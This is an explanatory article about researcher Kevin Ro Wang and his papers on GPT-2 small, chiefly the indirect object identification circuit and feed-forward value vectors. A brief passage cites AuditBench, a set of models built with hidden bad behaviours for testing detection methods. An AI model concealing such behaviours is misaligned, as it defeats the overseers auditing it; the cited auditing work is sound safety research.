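# Kevin Ro Wang and the Indirect Object Identification Circuit

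## Who is Kevin Ro Wang, and what do public sources establish?

Kevin Ro Wang is an AI researcher known mainly for one paper, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), and is the first of its five authors. The paper explains how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes one kind of sentence. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the second clause, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI.

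The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour through the computations of its internal parts. Earlier work in the field had mostly either explained simple behaviours in small models or described complicated behaviours in larger ones without much detail. Wang and colleagues sought a detailed explanation of behaviour in a model that was not built for study, and they believed theirs was the largest attempt of its kind. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is responsible for a given behaviour. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, a recorded discussion with Wang and two co-authors, Nanda said theirs was perhaps the third well-understood circuit in a real model.

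### The dated record

The earliest paper under Wang's name dates from March 2022. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) is about how a language model's feed-forward layers raise the scores of related words. Wang is third of the four authors and is listed as "Independent Researcher", while the other three list the Allen Institute for AI, Bar-Ilan University or both. The paper appeared at EMNLP 2022, a conference on language processing.

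By November 2022 Wang was at Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety. The IOI paper, *Interpretability in the Wild*, lists Redwood as the affiliation of all five authors. They presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop that year and then at ICLR 2023, one of the main machine learning conferences. The circuit has 26 attention heads in the November paper, but 28 in the workshop version's abstract and the abstract on the ICLR page.

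No later publications turn up under the same name. A computer science bibliography page titled *Kevin Ro Wang* lists only the two papers above, and ML Anthology's *Wang, Kevin Ro* lists only the IOI paper, once for the workshop and once for ICLR. Wang also helped explain the work in public, through the discussion with Nanda and a Twitter thread. The tutorial for TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, recommends the thread as an overview.

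There is no known public account of how Wang went from independent researcher in March to first author at Redwood in November, who recruited them, or what they did before 2022.

The only evidence on Wang's education is a line in *Circuit Discovery*, a page of notes by Yao and Prakash (2024) for a Northeastern University course, dated October 17, 2024. It describes Wang as "Freshman at Harvard (work done at Redwood Research)". If that was current, Wang started at Harvard almost two years after the IOI paper. But Yao and Prakash were summarising a paper for a class, and they may have copied an old biography. At least one of their other entries was current, since they list co-author Arthur Conmy at Google DeepMind, as do Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* three months later. Either way, the line doesn't establish whether Wang was enrolled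 anywhere in 2022, so it doesn't support calling the IOI paper the work of an undergraduate.

### Later work under the name Rowan Wang

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, provides a better lead to Wang's later career. In Shlegeris and Greenblatt's *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation about the organisation's history, he credits the IOI paper to "Rowan Wang". The paper has only one author named Wang. An AI tool edited the transcript, but it is hard to see how an error would turn "Kevin" into "Rowan", and "Ro" looks like a shortened form of "Rowan". It is therefore fairly safe to say that Wang has also gone by Rowan.

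It is less certain that every Rowan Wang in the AI safety literature is this one. ML Anthology's entry for *Wang, Rowan* has three papers from 2024 and 2025, on stopping models from reciting memorised text, a safeguard called "circuit breakers" (unrelated to circuits in the IOI sense), and protections that survive attempts to retrain a model. The paper on retraining, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), lists Rowan Wang's affiliations as Harvard University and Gray Swan AI, an AI security company. Harvard matches the course page. If the two are the same person, the paper's appearance in August 2024, before the autumn term was properly under way, makes it a little more likely that "freshman" was already out of date by October.

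Rowan Wang's profile on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models, is another piece of evidence. It lists interpretability as an interest and links to an account whose name contains parts of both "Kevin" and "Rowan". The profile's owner belongs to Lapis Labs, where several of the August 2024 paper's authors worked.

The most recent trace is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026), which presents a set of models with hidden bad behaviours for testing methods of finding those behaviours. Its last author is a Rowan Wang at Anthropic. In machine learning, the last author is often the project's supervisor. Conmy, also at Anthropic, is another author.

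No source explicitly says that these are all the same person. The shared university, field and Lapis Labs connection make a match likely for the 2024 papers. The only evidence linking the Anthropic post to the same person is the name, the field and the presence of a former co-author, so that match is a reasonable guess but too uncertain to state as fact in a biography.

### Redwood Research and the co-authors

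In 2022 Redwood was trying several approaches to interpretability. Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood colleague who did not work on the IOI paper, describe the period with considerable self-criticism. Greenblatt spent much of it studying how models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. The method rewrote the model as a sum of terms, starting with the effect of each earlier word on its own and then adding corrections for pairs and triples of words. This produced a long list of small heuristics with no compact description, and Redwood never published most of it. Shlegeris led the work on causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation by resampling every activation (internal value of the network) that should not matter if the explanation is correct. Around December 2022 Redwood was also running a training camp in mechanistic interpretability called REMIX.

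Greenblatt took a prediction that matters a lot to a model's overall accuracy and tried to explain whatever was there. Wang and colleagues instead picked IOI, partly because a simple procedure solves it: find the name that is not the subject of the last clause. That choice gave them better odds of finding something a person could follow, but it also makes their success weaker evidence about how legible the rest of a model would be.

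The order of names on the paper is nearly the only public evidence of who did what. Shlegeris recalls that Wang "came up with" the paper, and says Shlegeris's own part was urging Wang to "find the biggest circuit ever". Shlegeris said this in passing years later, and did not distinguish the contributions of the other three authors.

Alexandre Variengien, the second author, was at Redwood for the project. Yao and Prakash describe Variengien as an AI safety researcher at EffiSciences, a French non-profit, as of October 2024. This is the latest position on record.

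Conmy, also at Redwood in 2022, has the best-documented path of the group: Google DeepMind by October 2024 and Anthropic by February 2026.

Shlegeris stayed. Yao and Prakash give the title of chief technology officer in 2024, and the podcast with Greenblatt is a Redwood production.

Jacob Steinhardt, the last author, was affiliated with Redwood and held a post at the University of California, Berkeley. Steinhardt is now an associate professor at Berkeley and founded and runs Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for understanding advanced AI systems.

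### How a transformer predicts the next word

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each of the 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. Both of Wang's 2022 papers are about the steps the model takes to compute those probabilities from the text.

The model begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. It gets this vector by adding one that stands for the token to another that stands for the token's position in the text. From there the text passes through 12 layers, each with an attention part and then a feed-forward part. These parts do not replace the vector. They compute something from it and add the result back in. The running vector at each token position, which every layer reads and adds to, is the residual stream. At the end of the last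 layer it is simply a sum:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \text{(all attention head outputs)} + \text{(all feed-forward outputs)}$$

where $x_0$ is the starting vector. This is very convenient for anyone who wants to reverse-engineer the model, because it lets them ask how much each part put into the total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out a notation for this way of looking at transformers, and the IOI paper uses one close to it.

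In the sentence about Mary and John, the model makes its prediction at the last token, "to". The residual stream there starts with information only about the word "to" and its position. Only attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from earlier tokens to the current one, can move the name "Mary" there. GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads in each layer, 144 in total.

Each head does its work in two steps. It first decides where to take information from. It computes a vector called a query from the current position and a vector called a key from every position up to and including the current one, and it compares the query with each key. The better the match, the larger the share of attention that position gets, with the shares adding up to one. The head then computes a third vector, the value, from each position, and adds the values to the current residual stream in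 proportion to the shares. For position $t$ the output is

$$h_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_{OV}\, x_s$$

Here $x_s$ is the residual stream at position $s$, $A_{t,s}$ is the share of attention that goes from $t$ to $s$, and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix of learned weights that determines what the head copies. A separate matrix, $W_{QK}$, determines the attention shares. Wang and colleagues could therefore study where a head attends and what it writes separately. However, heads in later layers compute their queries, keys and values from a stream that earlier heads have already altered, so one head can change where another attends without directly changing the output.

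The feed-forward layer, or MLP, processes each token position separately. At the word "to" it can work on whatever the attention heads have brought there, but it has no access to the position of "Mary". In the form that Geva and colleagues use, which leaves out some constant terms, it computes

$$\text{FFN}(x) = f(W_K x)\, W_V$$

The first matrix turns the 768 numbers into 3,072, the function $f$ shrinks most of the negative ones to near zero, and the second matrix turns the result back into 768 numbers for the residual stream. K and V again stand for keys and values, but these are unrelated to the keys and values in attention. The paper with Geva is about these layers, while the IOI paper is almost entirely about attention heads.

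After the last layer the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by one more matrix, which gives a score for each of the 50,257 tokens. These scores are the logits. To get probabilities, the model raises the constant $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total. For two candidate names the total cancels:

$$\frac{p(\text{Mary})}{p(\text{John})} = e^{\,z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}}}$$

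where $z$ is the logit. If Mary's logit is higher by 3, the model gives Mary about 20 times the probability of John, however likely it thinks "the" or "his" might be. The logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name is the logit difference, and it is the main measure in the IOI paper. Because the final vector is a sum, one can also estimate how much a single head adds to this difference directly. It is an estimate because the rescaling step depends on the whole vector, and Wang and colleagues found no simple way to correct for it.

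Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and whose edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. A circuit is a part of this graph responsible for some behaviour. Chris Olah and others had earlier used the word at a finer grain, with nodes that were meaningful directions inside the network's vectors. Using whole components has the practical advantage that a researcher can switch off an attention head and see what happens, and Wang and colleagues build this into their definition of a circuit. To test a proposed circuit by itself, they replace the output of every attention head outside it with an average taken over similar sentences, run the model, and check how strongly the model still predicts "Mary".

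## What did Wang's earlier paper find about how transformers build predictions?

Wang, Mor Geva, Avi Caciularu and Yoav Goldberg mainly claimed in their paper that each feed-forward layer adds thousands of small vectors to the residual stream, and that a person can often read one of those vectors as a group of related words. Geva and Caciularu are credited as equal contributors. The paper does not describe who did what, so we can't tell which parts were Wang's.

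### Splitting a layer's output into pieces

Geva and colleagues wrote the second step of a feed-forward layer, from 3,072 numbers back to 768 in GPT-2 small, as a sum:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{3072} m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

Each $v_i$ is a value vector, a list of 768 learned numbers that stays the same for any text. The layer computes the coefficient $m_i$ by comparing the residual stream with a key vector $k_i$, so $m_i$ depends on the text. Geva and colleagues call the product $m_i v_i$ a sub-update. With 12 layers, GPT-2 small has 36,864 value vectors. Their coefficients differ from token to token, and only a few are high for any one token.

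So far this is only algebra. The interpretation comes from using the matrix that produces the logits, which has one vector $e_w$ for each token $w$, before the last layer. Geva and colleagues applied it to the residual stream at every layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. One sub-update then changes the provisional prediction like this:

$$p(w \mid x + m_i v_i) \;\propto\; \exp(e_w \cdot x)\,\exp(e_w \cdot m_i v_i)$$

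The sub-update multiplies the unnormalised probability of $w$ by the second factor. Part of that factor, $e_w \cdot v_i$, is the same for every input, so a researcher can compute it for the whole vocabulary without running the model on any text. Sorting the results ranks the words that each value vector promotes.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a value vector has a score of 0.5 with "coffee" and −0.1 with "tractor", and that its coefficient on some text is 3. This multiplies the unnormalised probability of "coffee" by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, and that of "tractor" by $e^{-0.3}$, or about 0.74. If the two words were equally likely before, "coffee" is now about six times as likely as "tractor". The actual probability of "coffee" still depends on the rest of the vocabulary. If every word had received the same factor of 4.5, no probabilities would have changed. Geva and colleagues therefore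 simplify when they treat any positive score as a rise in probability.

The formula also leaves out the rescaling that GPT-2 applies before it computes logits. They compared each vector's top 30 words with and without rescaling, and the two lists overlapped by 64.5% on average, against roughly zero for random vectors. The omission therefore probably matters little for reading the lists.

### Are the word lists readable?

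Graduate students in language processing looked at the top 30 words for each of 120 value vectors from GPT-2 small and 160 from WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They looked for patterns that covered at least four of the 30 words and labeled each pattern as semantic (such as mammals) or syntactic (such as past-tense verbs). WikiLM had a third label for names, because its vocabulary contains many of them. One GPT-2 vector had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "burgers" and "sushi" near the top, and another had "which", "whose" and "whom".

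In GPT-2, the students tied 37% of the top words to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. That is about 11 words on a typical list of 30, compared with about five on a random one. In WikiLM the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. The difference in GPT-2 is clear, but most of the words on a list still fitted nothing the students could name, and some of the matches are the kind that people find in noise. The difference is proportionally larger for semantic patterns alone, which covered 24.9% of the words for real GPT-2 vectors and 4% for random ones. In WikiLM, the only patterns in the random lists were names.

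Geva and colleagues thought these figures were underestimates because the task was hard (one vector took 8.5 minutes on average), many tokens are rare words or word fragments, and some patterns require knowledge an annotator may lack, such as which European villages are near rivers. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much the students missed.

They also read the output of a whole layer, with all its sub-updates added together. For GPT-2, the share of words with a concept was 46%, compared with 37% for single value vectors. With stopwords and punctuation removed, the whole-layer share fell to 11.8%, while the share for single value vectors barely changed, at 36.7%. This is the best argument in the paper for splitting the layer up.

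### Promotion and elimination

A word can reach the top of the ranking because a layer pushes it up or pushes its rivals down. Geva and colleagues tried to tell which happens, using 2,000 passages and a larger GPT-2 with 24 layers. In each layer they took the ten largest sub-updates, measured as $|m_i|$ times the length of $v_i$, and looked at the scores these gave to the words involved in two kinds of event. In a "saturation" event, the model's eventual answer takes first place and keeps it. In an "elimination" event, a leading candidate drops the most.

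| Model | Event | Highest score | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Saturation | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2 | Elimination | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| WikiLM | Saturation | 1.2 | under 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM | Elimination | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

The words that lost first place had a mean score close to zero, not the clearly negative scores expected if feed-forward layers worked by elimination. They seem to have lost because other words overtook them, and Geva and colleagues concluded that the layers work mainly by promotion. The evidence is better for GPT-2 than for WikiLM, where even the winning words had a mean near zero and the case for promotion depends on their highest scores. The sign of a score also needs cautious interpretation, because zero is neutral only if the average word also scores about zero.

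The pattern did not hold in the last few layers of both models, where some sub-updates sharply lowered the leading candidate's score. Geva and colleagues traced these extreme reductions to small groups of vectors, under 2% of the total, that promoted either very rare words or very common ones. These vectors were mostly active when the text had three tokens or fewer, or when the next word was obvious.

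Later work is consistent with promotion first and suppression near the end. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), models had to give several correct answers to one question, such as cities in a country. From the middle layers on, the feed-forward layers raised the logits of all the answers, including those the model had already given, and later layers lowered the logits of the repeats. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, studied neurons in 12 newer models. A neuron is one value vector together with the input weights that set its coefficient. Neurons in the early and middle layers mostly strengthened the directions they detected in the residual stream, while those in later layers tended to weaken them. Because these are directions rather than words, the result bears on the 2022 claim only indirectly, but it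 suggests that the unusual behaviour of the last layers was not limited to the two older models.

### Two applications

If value vectors promote concepts, raising the coefficients of the right ones should change what a model writes. Geva and colleagues searched the vectors' word lists for words like "safe", "thank" and "peaceful", picked ten vectors in under five minutes, and fixed their coefficients at 3, which is high for this model. They then ran the model on 1,225 prompts that tend to draw out very toxic text. The share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with its perplexity rising from 21.7 to 25.3.

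An existing method, self-debiasing, which lowers the probability of words that a toxic prompt would encourage, cut toxicity to 37.2% with a smaller rise in perplexity, to 23.9. Banning a list of words cut toxicity to 46.9%. The most informative comparison used ten vectors that the researchers drew at random from those whose word lists an automatic toxicity grader had scored as harmless. Turning these up reduced toxicity only to 52.7%, so choosing vectors by reading their lists for a coherent theme did help, although one hand-picked set of ten is a small sample.

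The experiment shows that forcing these vectors on can steer a model. The evidence that they explain how training makes a model less toxic is weaker. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimisation, a training method that teaches a model to favour one response over another. They identified the neurons whose ten top words included a toxic one, and set only those neurons to the activation levels they had after training. This reproduced 19.7% of the drop in toxicity in the 24-layer GPT-2, and less than 2% in three newer models. The rest came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons, most of which nobody would pick out by reading their top words.

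The second application was a way to save computation. A model's top prediction sometimes stops changing well before the last layer (a "saturation event"), and Geva and colleagues guessed that the dominant sub-updates would show when this had happened. They sorted value vectors into clusters and recorded which clusters were active at saturation events. On new text, they stopped the model at the first layer where the active clusters looked more like those at saturation events than those at other times. On WikiLM, stopping early gave the same word as the full model 94.1% of the time and saved 20% of the computation, or 3.2 layers out of 16. Simple classifiers that used the residual stream did about as well, giving the same word 94.4% of the time and saving 18.8%. They did not try the rule on GPT-2, where about a third of predictions needed every layer, compared with 15% for WikiLM. They warned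 against using either application in the real world without further work.

### Later tests of reading the vectors as words

Geva and colleagues acknowledged that their method relied on people inspecting lists of tokens, so it might depend on how a model splits text into tokens. They also noted that value vectors might take on new meanings when combined, and that they had not studied how feed-forward layers interact with attention heads.

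Other researchers adopted the idea anyway. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, includes it as a way to see which tokens a neuron promotes. The main limitation it gives is that the method assumes the model's internal vectors use the same coordinates as its output vocabulary.

Geva's own group made the most direct revision in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026). They observed that most neurons mix several concepts, so a single ranked list of words blurs them together. Their method rotates a neuron's vector slightly until its scores are concentrated on a few words, records that direction as a "vocabulary channel", hides those words and repeats the search, 50 times in all. For example, one neuron in Google's Gemma-2-2B promotes words like "negative" and "positive", along with closing brackets in code,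 when its activation is positive. A negative activation flips the signs, so the neuron promotes "wasn't", "until" and "waiting" instead, a second role that a reader would miss by looking only at its top 30 words.

To check that the channels were real, they removed one channel from a value vector and prompted the model to put what remained into words. The words of the removed channel became 87% to 90% rarer. Removing a different channel from the same vector made those words slightly more common.

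Avrahamy and colleagues also compared channels with the plain word lists for 20 Gemma neurons. Of the top words in the channels, 97.1% were outside the top 200 of the plain list. When they split the plain list into successive blocks of 50 words and treated each block as a channel, the resulting descriptions matched the right texts only 4% of the time, compared with 55% to 60% for real channels and 20% for guessing. These comparisons used the vectors that control when a neuron fires, while the 2022 paper examined the vectors that a neuron writes. The results make it likely that the old lists missed a lot, but they don't measure how much. The new method also cannot find anything a neuron might do that doesn't line up with words.

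Even an accurate word list describes only a neuron's effect on the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a component that responds to sentences about business competition and promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Knowing only what activates the component or only what it promotes isn't enough to work out what it is for. Across several models, they found that descriptions from word lists better predicted a component's effect on the output, while descriptions from the texts that activate it better predicted which inputs it responds to. Combining the two usually worked best.

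A different challenge came from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to break a model's activity into simpler features. If those features were much easier to understand, there would be little reason to study value vectors. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) had one author judge 50 feed-forward features and 50 autoencoder features without knowing which were which. Eight of the feed-forward features and nine of the autoencoder features expressed a concept, while most of each (36 and 35) had no clear pattern. The annotator worked from texts that activated the features, so the study doesn't test word lists, but it does suggest that value vectors were reasonable to study.

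Vectors are hardest to read as words in the early layers. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained several models of the same size and layout as GPT-2 small and converted each layer's own output into scores over the vocabulary. Through most of the network, the feed-forward layers' scores were about 85° from the model's final logits, so they had almost nothing to do with the eventual answer. The angle shrank to about 55° only in the last four layers. This is compatible with the results of Geva and colleagues, because Oskin measured whole layers, which they had already found much less readable than single vectors. But a vector in layer 3 that produces a list of food words may be doing something for later layers that has little to do with predicting the name of a food.

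## How does GPT-2 small work out who receives the drink?

A simple procedure solves the IOI task. To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it finds the names, drops the one that appears twice, and outputs the other. Wang and colleagues claimed that GPT-2 small does roughly this, relying mostly on 26 of its 144 attention heads. The circuit uses each of these heads at a single word of the sentence, so it covers only 1.1% of the possible combinations of head and word position.

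They tested the model on sentences generated from 15 templates, which they filled with 100 common first names and short lists of places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, the mean logit difference was 3.56, a difference that makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the repeated one. The model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time, but gave it an average probability of 49%, because words other than names can also follow "to". For one such sentence in TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a worked replication with simpler methods, "Mary" got 70%, and "the", "John" and "them" got between 4% and 5% each.

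### Knockouts and path patching

To test whether a head matters, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average over a reference set of sentences, a method called mean ablation. This removes information that varies between the sentences and keeps what they share. They chose this over setting the output to zero, which gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model depend on the head's usual output.

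The choice of reference set matters a lot. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences loses the name "John" but keeps the fact that some name appears twice, which the model needs for the task. Wang and colleagues mistakenly used such an average in an early version, and knocking out the heads that detect the repetition seemed to have little effect. They then switched to averages from sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". They took a separate average for each template so that the knockout would preserve information about grammar.

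A knockout shows that a head matters, but not where its output goes. For that they introduced path patching, which measures the effect of one component on another along direct routes only. To test whether head A affects head B directly:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three random names, and save every head's output.
2. Run the original sentence again with A's output taken from the random-name version and every other head held at its original output. Record what B would compute from this altered residual stream.
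3. Run the original sentence a last time with B using the recorded values, and let everything after B respond as usual.

The fall in the logit difference measures how much the task depends on the route from A to B. Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 rules out routes through a third head, but the signal can still pass through feed-forward layers. Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards, looking each time for the heads that fed the ones they had just found. They ended up with seven classes of heads. In their notation, 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, both counted from zero.

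| Class | Heads | Main attention | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" → "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" → "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" → names (varies) | Compensates for missing Name Movers |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" → second "John" | Steers Name Movers away from "John" |
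| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" → first "John" | Signals the repetition and its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" → "went" | Signals the repetition and its position |
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" → first "John" | Records at "went" that "John" came just before |

### Copying "Mary"

Three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, had a large positive direct effect on the logit difference. On average they gave 59% of their attention to the correct name, and the more attention they gave a name, the more they raised its logit (correlation above 0.81).

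To check that these Name Mover Heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, just after the first feed-forward layer, and multiplied it by the head's $W_{OV}$ matrix. This simulates a head that gives all its attention to that name. They then converted the result into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

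A Name Mover would copy "John" just as readily, so Wang and colleagues had to explain why it attends to "Mary". Using path patching into the Name Movers' queries, they found four earlier heads: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four at once moved the Name Movers' attention away from "Mary" and towards the first "John". They called these heads S-Inhibition Heads, where S stands for the subject, John.

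These heads could steer attention in two ways. They could pass on the name to avoid, or the position to avoid. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues ran the model on the original sentences but replaced the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs with outputs from altered ones. For instance, "When Mary and John" becomes "When John and Mary", with John still giving the drink. The repeated name is the same, but its first occurrence has moved. The logit differences were:

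| Position signal | Original name signal | Random name | Names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 2.45 | 1.77 |
| Inverted | −0.99 | −1.96 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position alone was enough to make the model prefer "John", while swapping the names alone was not. A simple sum fits all six results with an average error of 7% of the normal score:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{name}}$$

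Each $s$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 0 for a random name. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the name signal. It appears to be relative, because adding words at the start of the sentence barely changed the result (3.56 before, 3.57 after). Wang and colleagues expected it to encode mainly the distance between the two occurrences of "John", but didn't establish exactly what it contains.

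Later work supports the importance of these four heads. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads whose outputs at the last token, when swapped between inputs, could account for the behaviour. With a threshold of 0.9, this set in GPT-2 small was three of the four S-Inhibition Heads. No single head in the model scored above 0.073, and no pair above 0.466, so testing heads one at a time would badly understate their combined effect.

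### Detecting the repeated name

The S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "John", but they pass on the position of the first, so something must have already brought that information to the second "John". Path patching into the S-Inhibition Heads' values revealed four heads with a clear effect.

Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, are Duplicate Token Heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to "went", the word after the first "John", as induction heads do. Induction heads usually continue repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier "B" and raises its logit. To do this it needs a Previous Token Head, which records at "B" that "A" came just before. Path patching into the Induction Heads' keys at "went" identified two Previous Token Heads, 2.2 and 4.11.

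Wang and colleagues also tested these labels outside the IOI task. They gave the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again, so that neither grammar nor meaning could help. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attention to the earlier copy of a token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for attention to the token after that copy. Wang and colleagues described the three remaining heads in these classes, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which had less clear-cut attention patterns, as "fuzzy".

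Induction heads seem more complex than this task requires, since the model doesn't need to predict "went" again. The guess in TransformerLens is that they already existed for other purposes and respond only to repeated tokens, so training could reuse them to detect repetition.

To check where the position signal comes from, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads with their outputs on sentences that had a different position signal. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads directly. Changing the repeated name but leaving it in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. These heads therefore supply the position signal and almost none of the name signal. The name signal may not need a separate source, because the S-Inhibition Heads attend to a position that already holds "John".

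Wang and colleagues said they ran out of time to check these mechanisms in the weights. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, have since checked some of them by splitting GPT-2 small's weight matrices into 442,368 simple components. In head 3.0, the main components behind the attention from one "John" to the other respond mainly to the token "John", and deleting them greatly weakened that attention. In head 5.5, a query component for names matches a key component for words that follow a name, and deleting this pair removed all attention to "went". The pair isn't specific to "John", so it doesn't explain how the head would pick out "went" if another name earlier in the sentence also had a word after it.

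### Heads that lower the right answer, and heads that compensate

Path patching to the logits also revealed two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the logit of the correct answer, "Mary", even though they attend to it as the Name Movers do. Wang and colleagues speculated that these Negative Name Movers help the model hedge, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, gave a more general account of head 10.7. When earlier layers predict a word that is already in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it suppresses a second "love", which leaves more probability for "war". When they removed everything the head does except this, 76.9% of its effect on ordinary web text remained. In the IOI sentence, the Name Movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so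 the head suppresses it. On this account, the head corrects for too much copying in general, but the correction happens to be unhelpful here.

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had changed what they did, and the team named the eight with the largest effects Backup Name Movers. Four of them behave much like ordinary Name Movers even before the knockout. Two attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both, one favours the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. Wang and colleagues set the cut-off for including a head at an effect of 2%, which they said was arbitrary.

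A TransformerLens example with eight sentences shows how misleading it can be to judge a head only by removing it. Head 9.9 directly contributed 2.99 of a logit difference of 3.55, so removing it should have left 0.57, but it left 2.92, as if the head hardly mattered. The largest change was in the negative head 10.7, which reduced the logit difference by about 1 less than before, while the backup head 10.10 added about 0.8. When McDougall and colleagues removed all three Name Movers, they attributed 39% of the compensation by later heads to the two negative heads, which had less copying to suppress.

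Wang and colleagues suggested that the model has backup heads because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so favors networks that still work when parts are missing. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in models trained without it. According to a comment on the forum post for *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Conmy also mentioned backup heads in GPT-Neo, another model trained without dropout. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found compensation in several model families and sizes, although it was usually incomplete and varied a lot from one text to another.

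It is also unclear whether "backup" is the right word. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes one backup head that already gave 29% of its attention to the correct name in the intact model. Removing the Name Movers raised this head's direct contribution to the logit difference from 0.07 to 0.21. But removing a head completely cannot show whether another head switches on in response or was already reacting to the removed head's signal.

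Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this by varying the signal's strength in steps. Of the ten IOI heads their method could reach, seven responded roughly in proportion, all pushing against the signal. The researchers concluded that these heads already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that a knockout only releases this opposition. This explanation fits the negative heads well. It is plausible for the backup heads, but three of the ten heads did not fit, and most of the paper's evidence comes from a different task in newer models.

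### Does the circuit account for the model's behaviour?

Backup heads make it hard to know when a circuit is finished, so Wang and colleagues proposed three tests. Let $M$ be the whole model and $C$ the circuit. For any set of attention heads, let $F$ be the average logit difference after knocking out every head outside that set.

Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform like the model:

$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46$$

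The full model scores $F(M) = 3.56$, and the circuit reaches 87% of that. But the appendix table for the minimality test gives the intact circuit a score of 2.62, which would be 74%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the 87% figure is less certain.

Faithfulness alone is too easy to satisfy. Suppose a model contains two separate mechanisms and either one can do the task. A circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful, but it would leave out half of what the model uses. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same heads $K$. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, this gap should be small:

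$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

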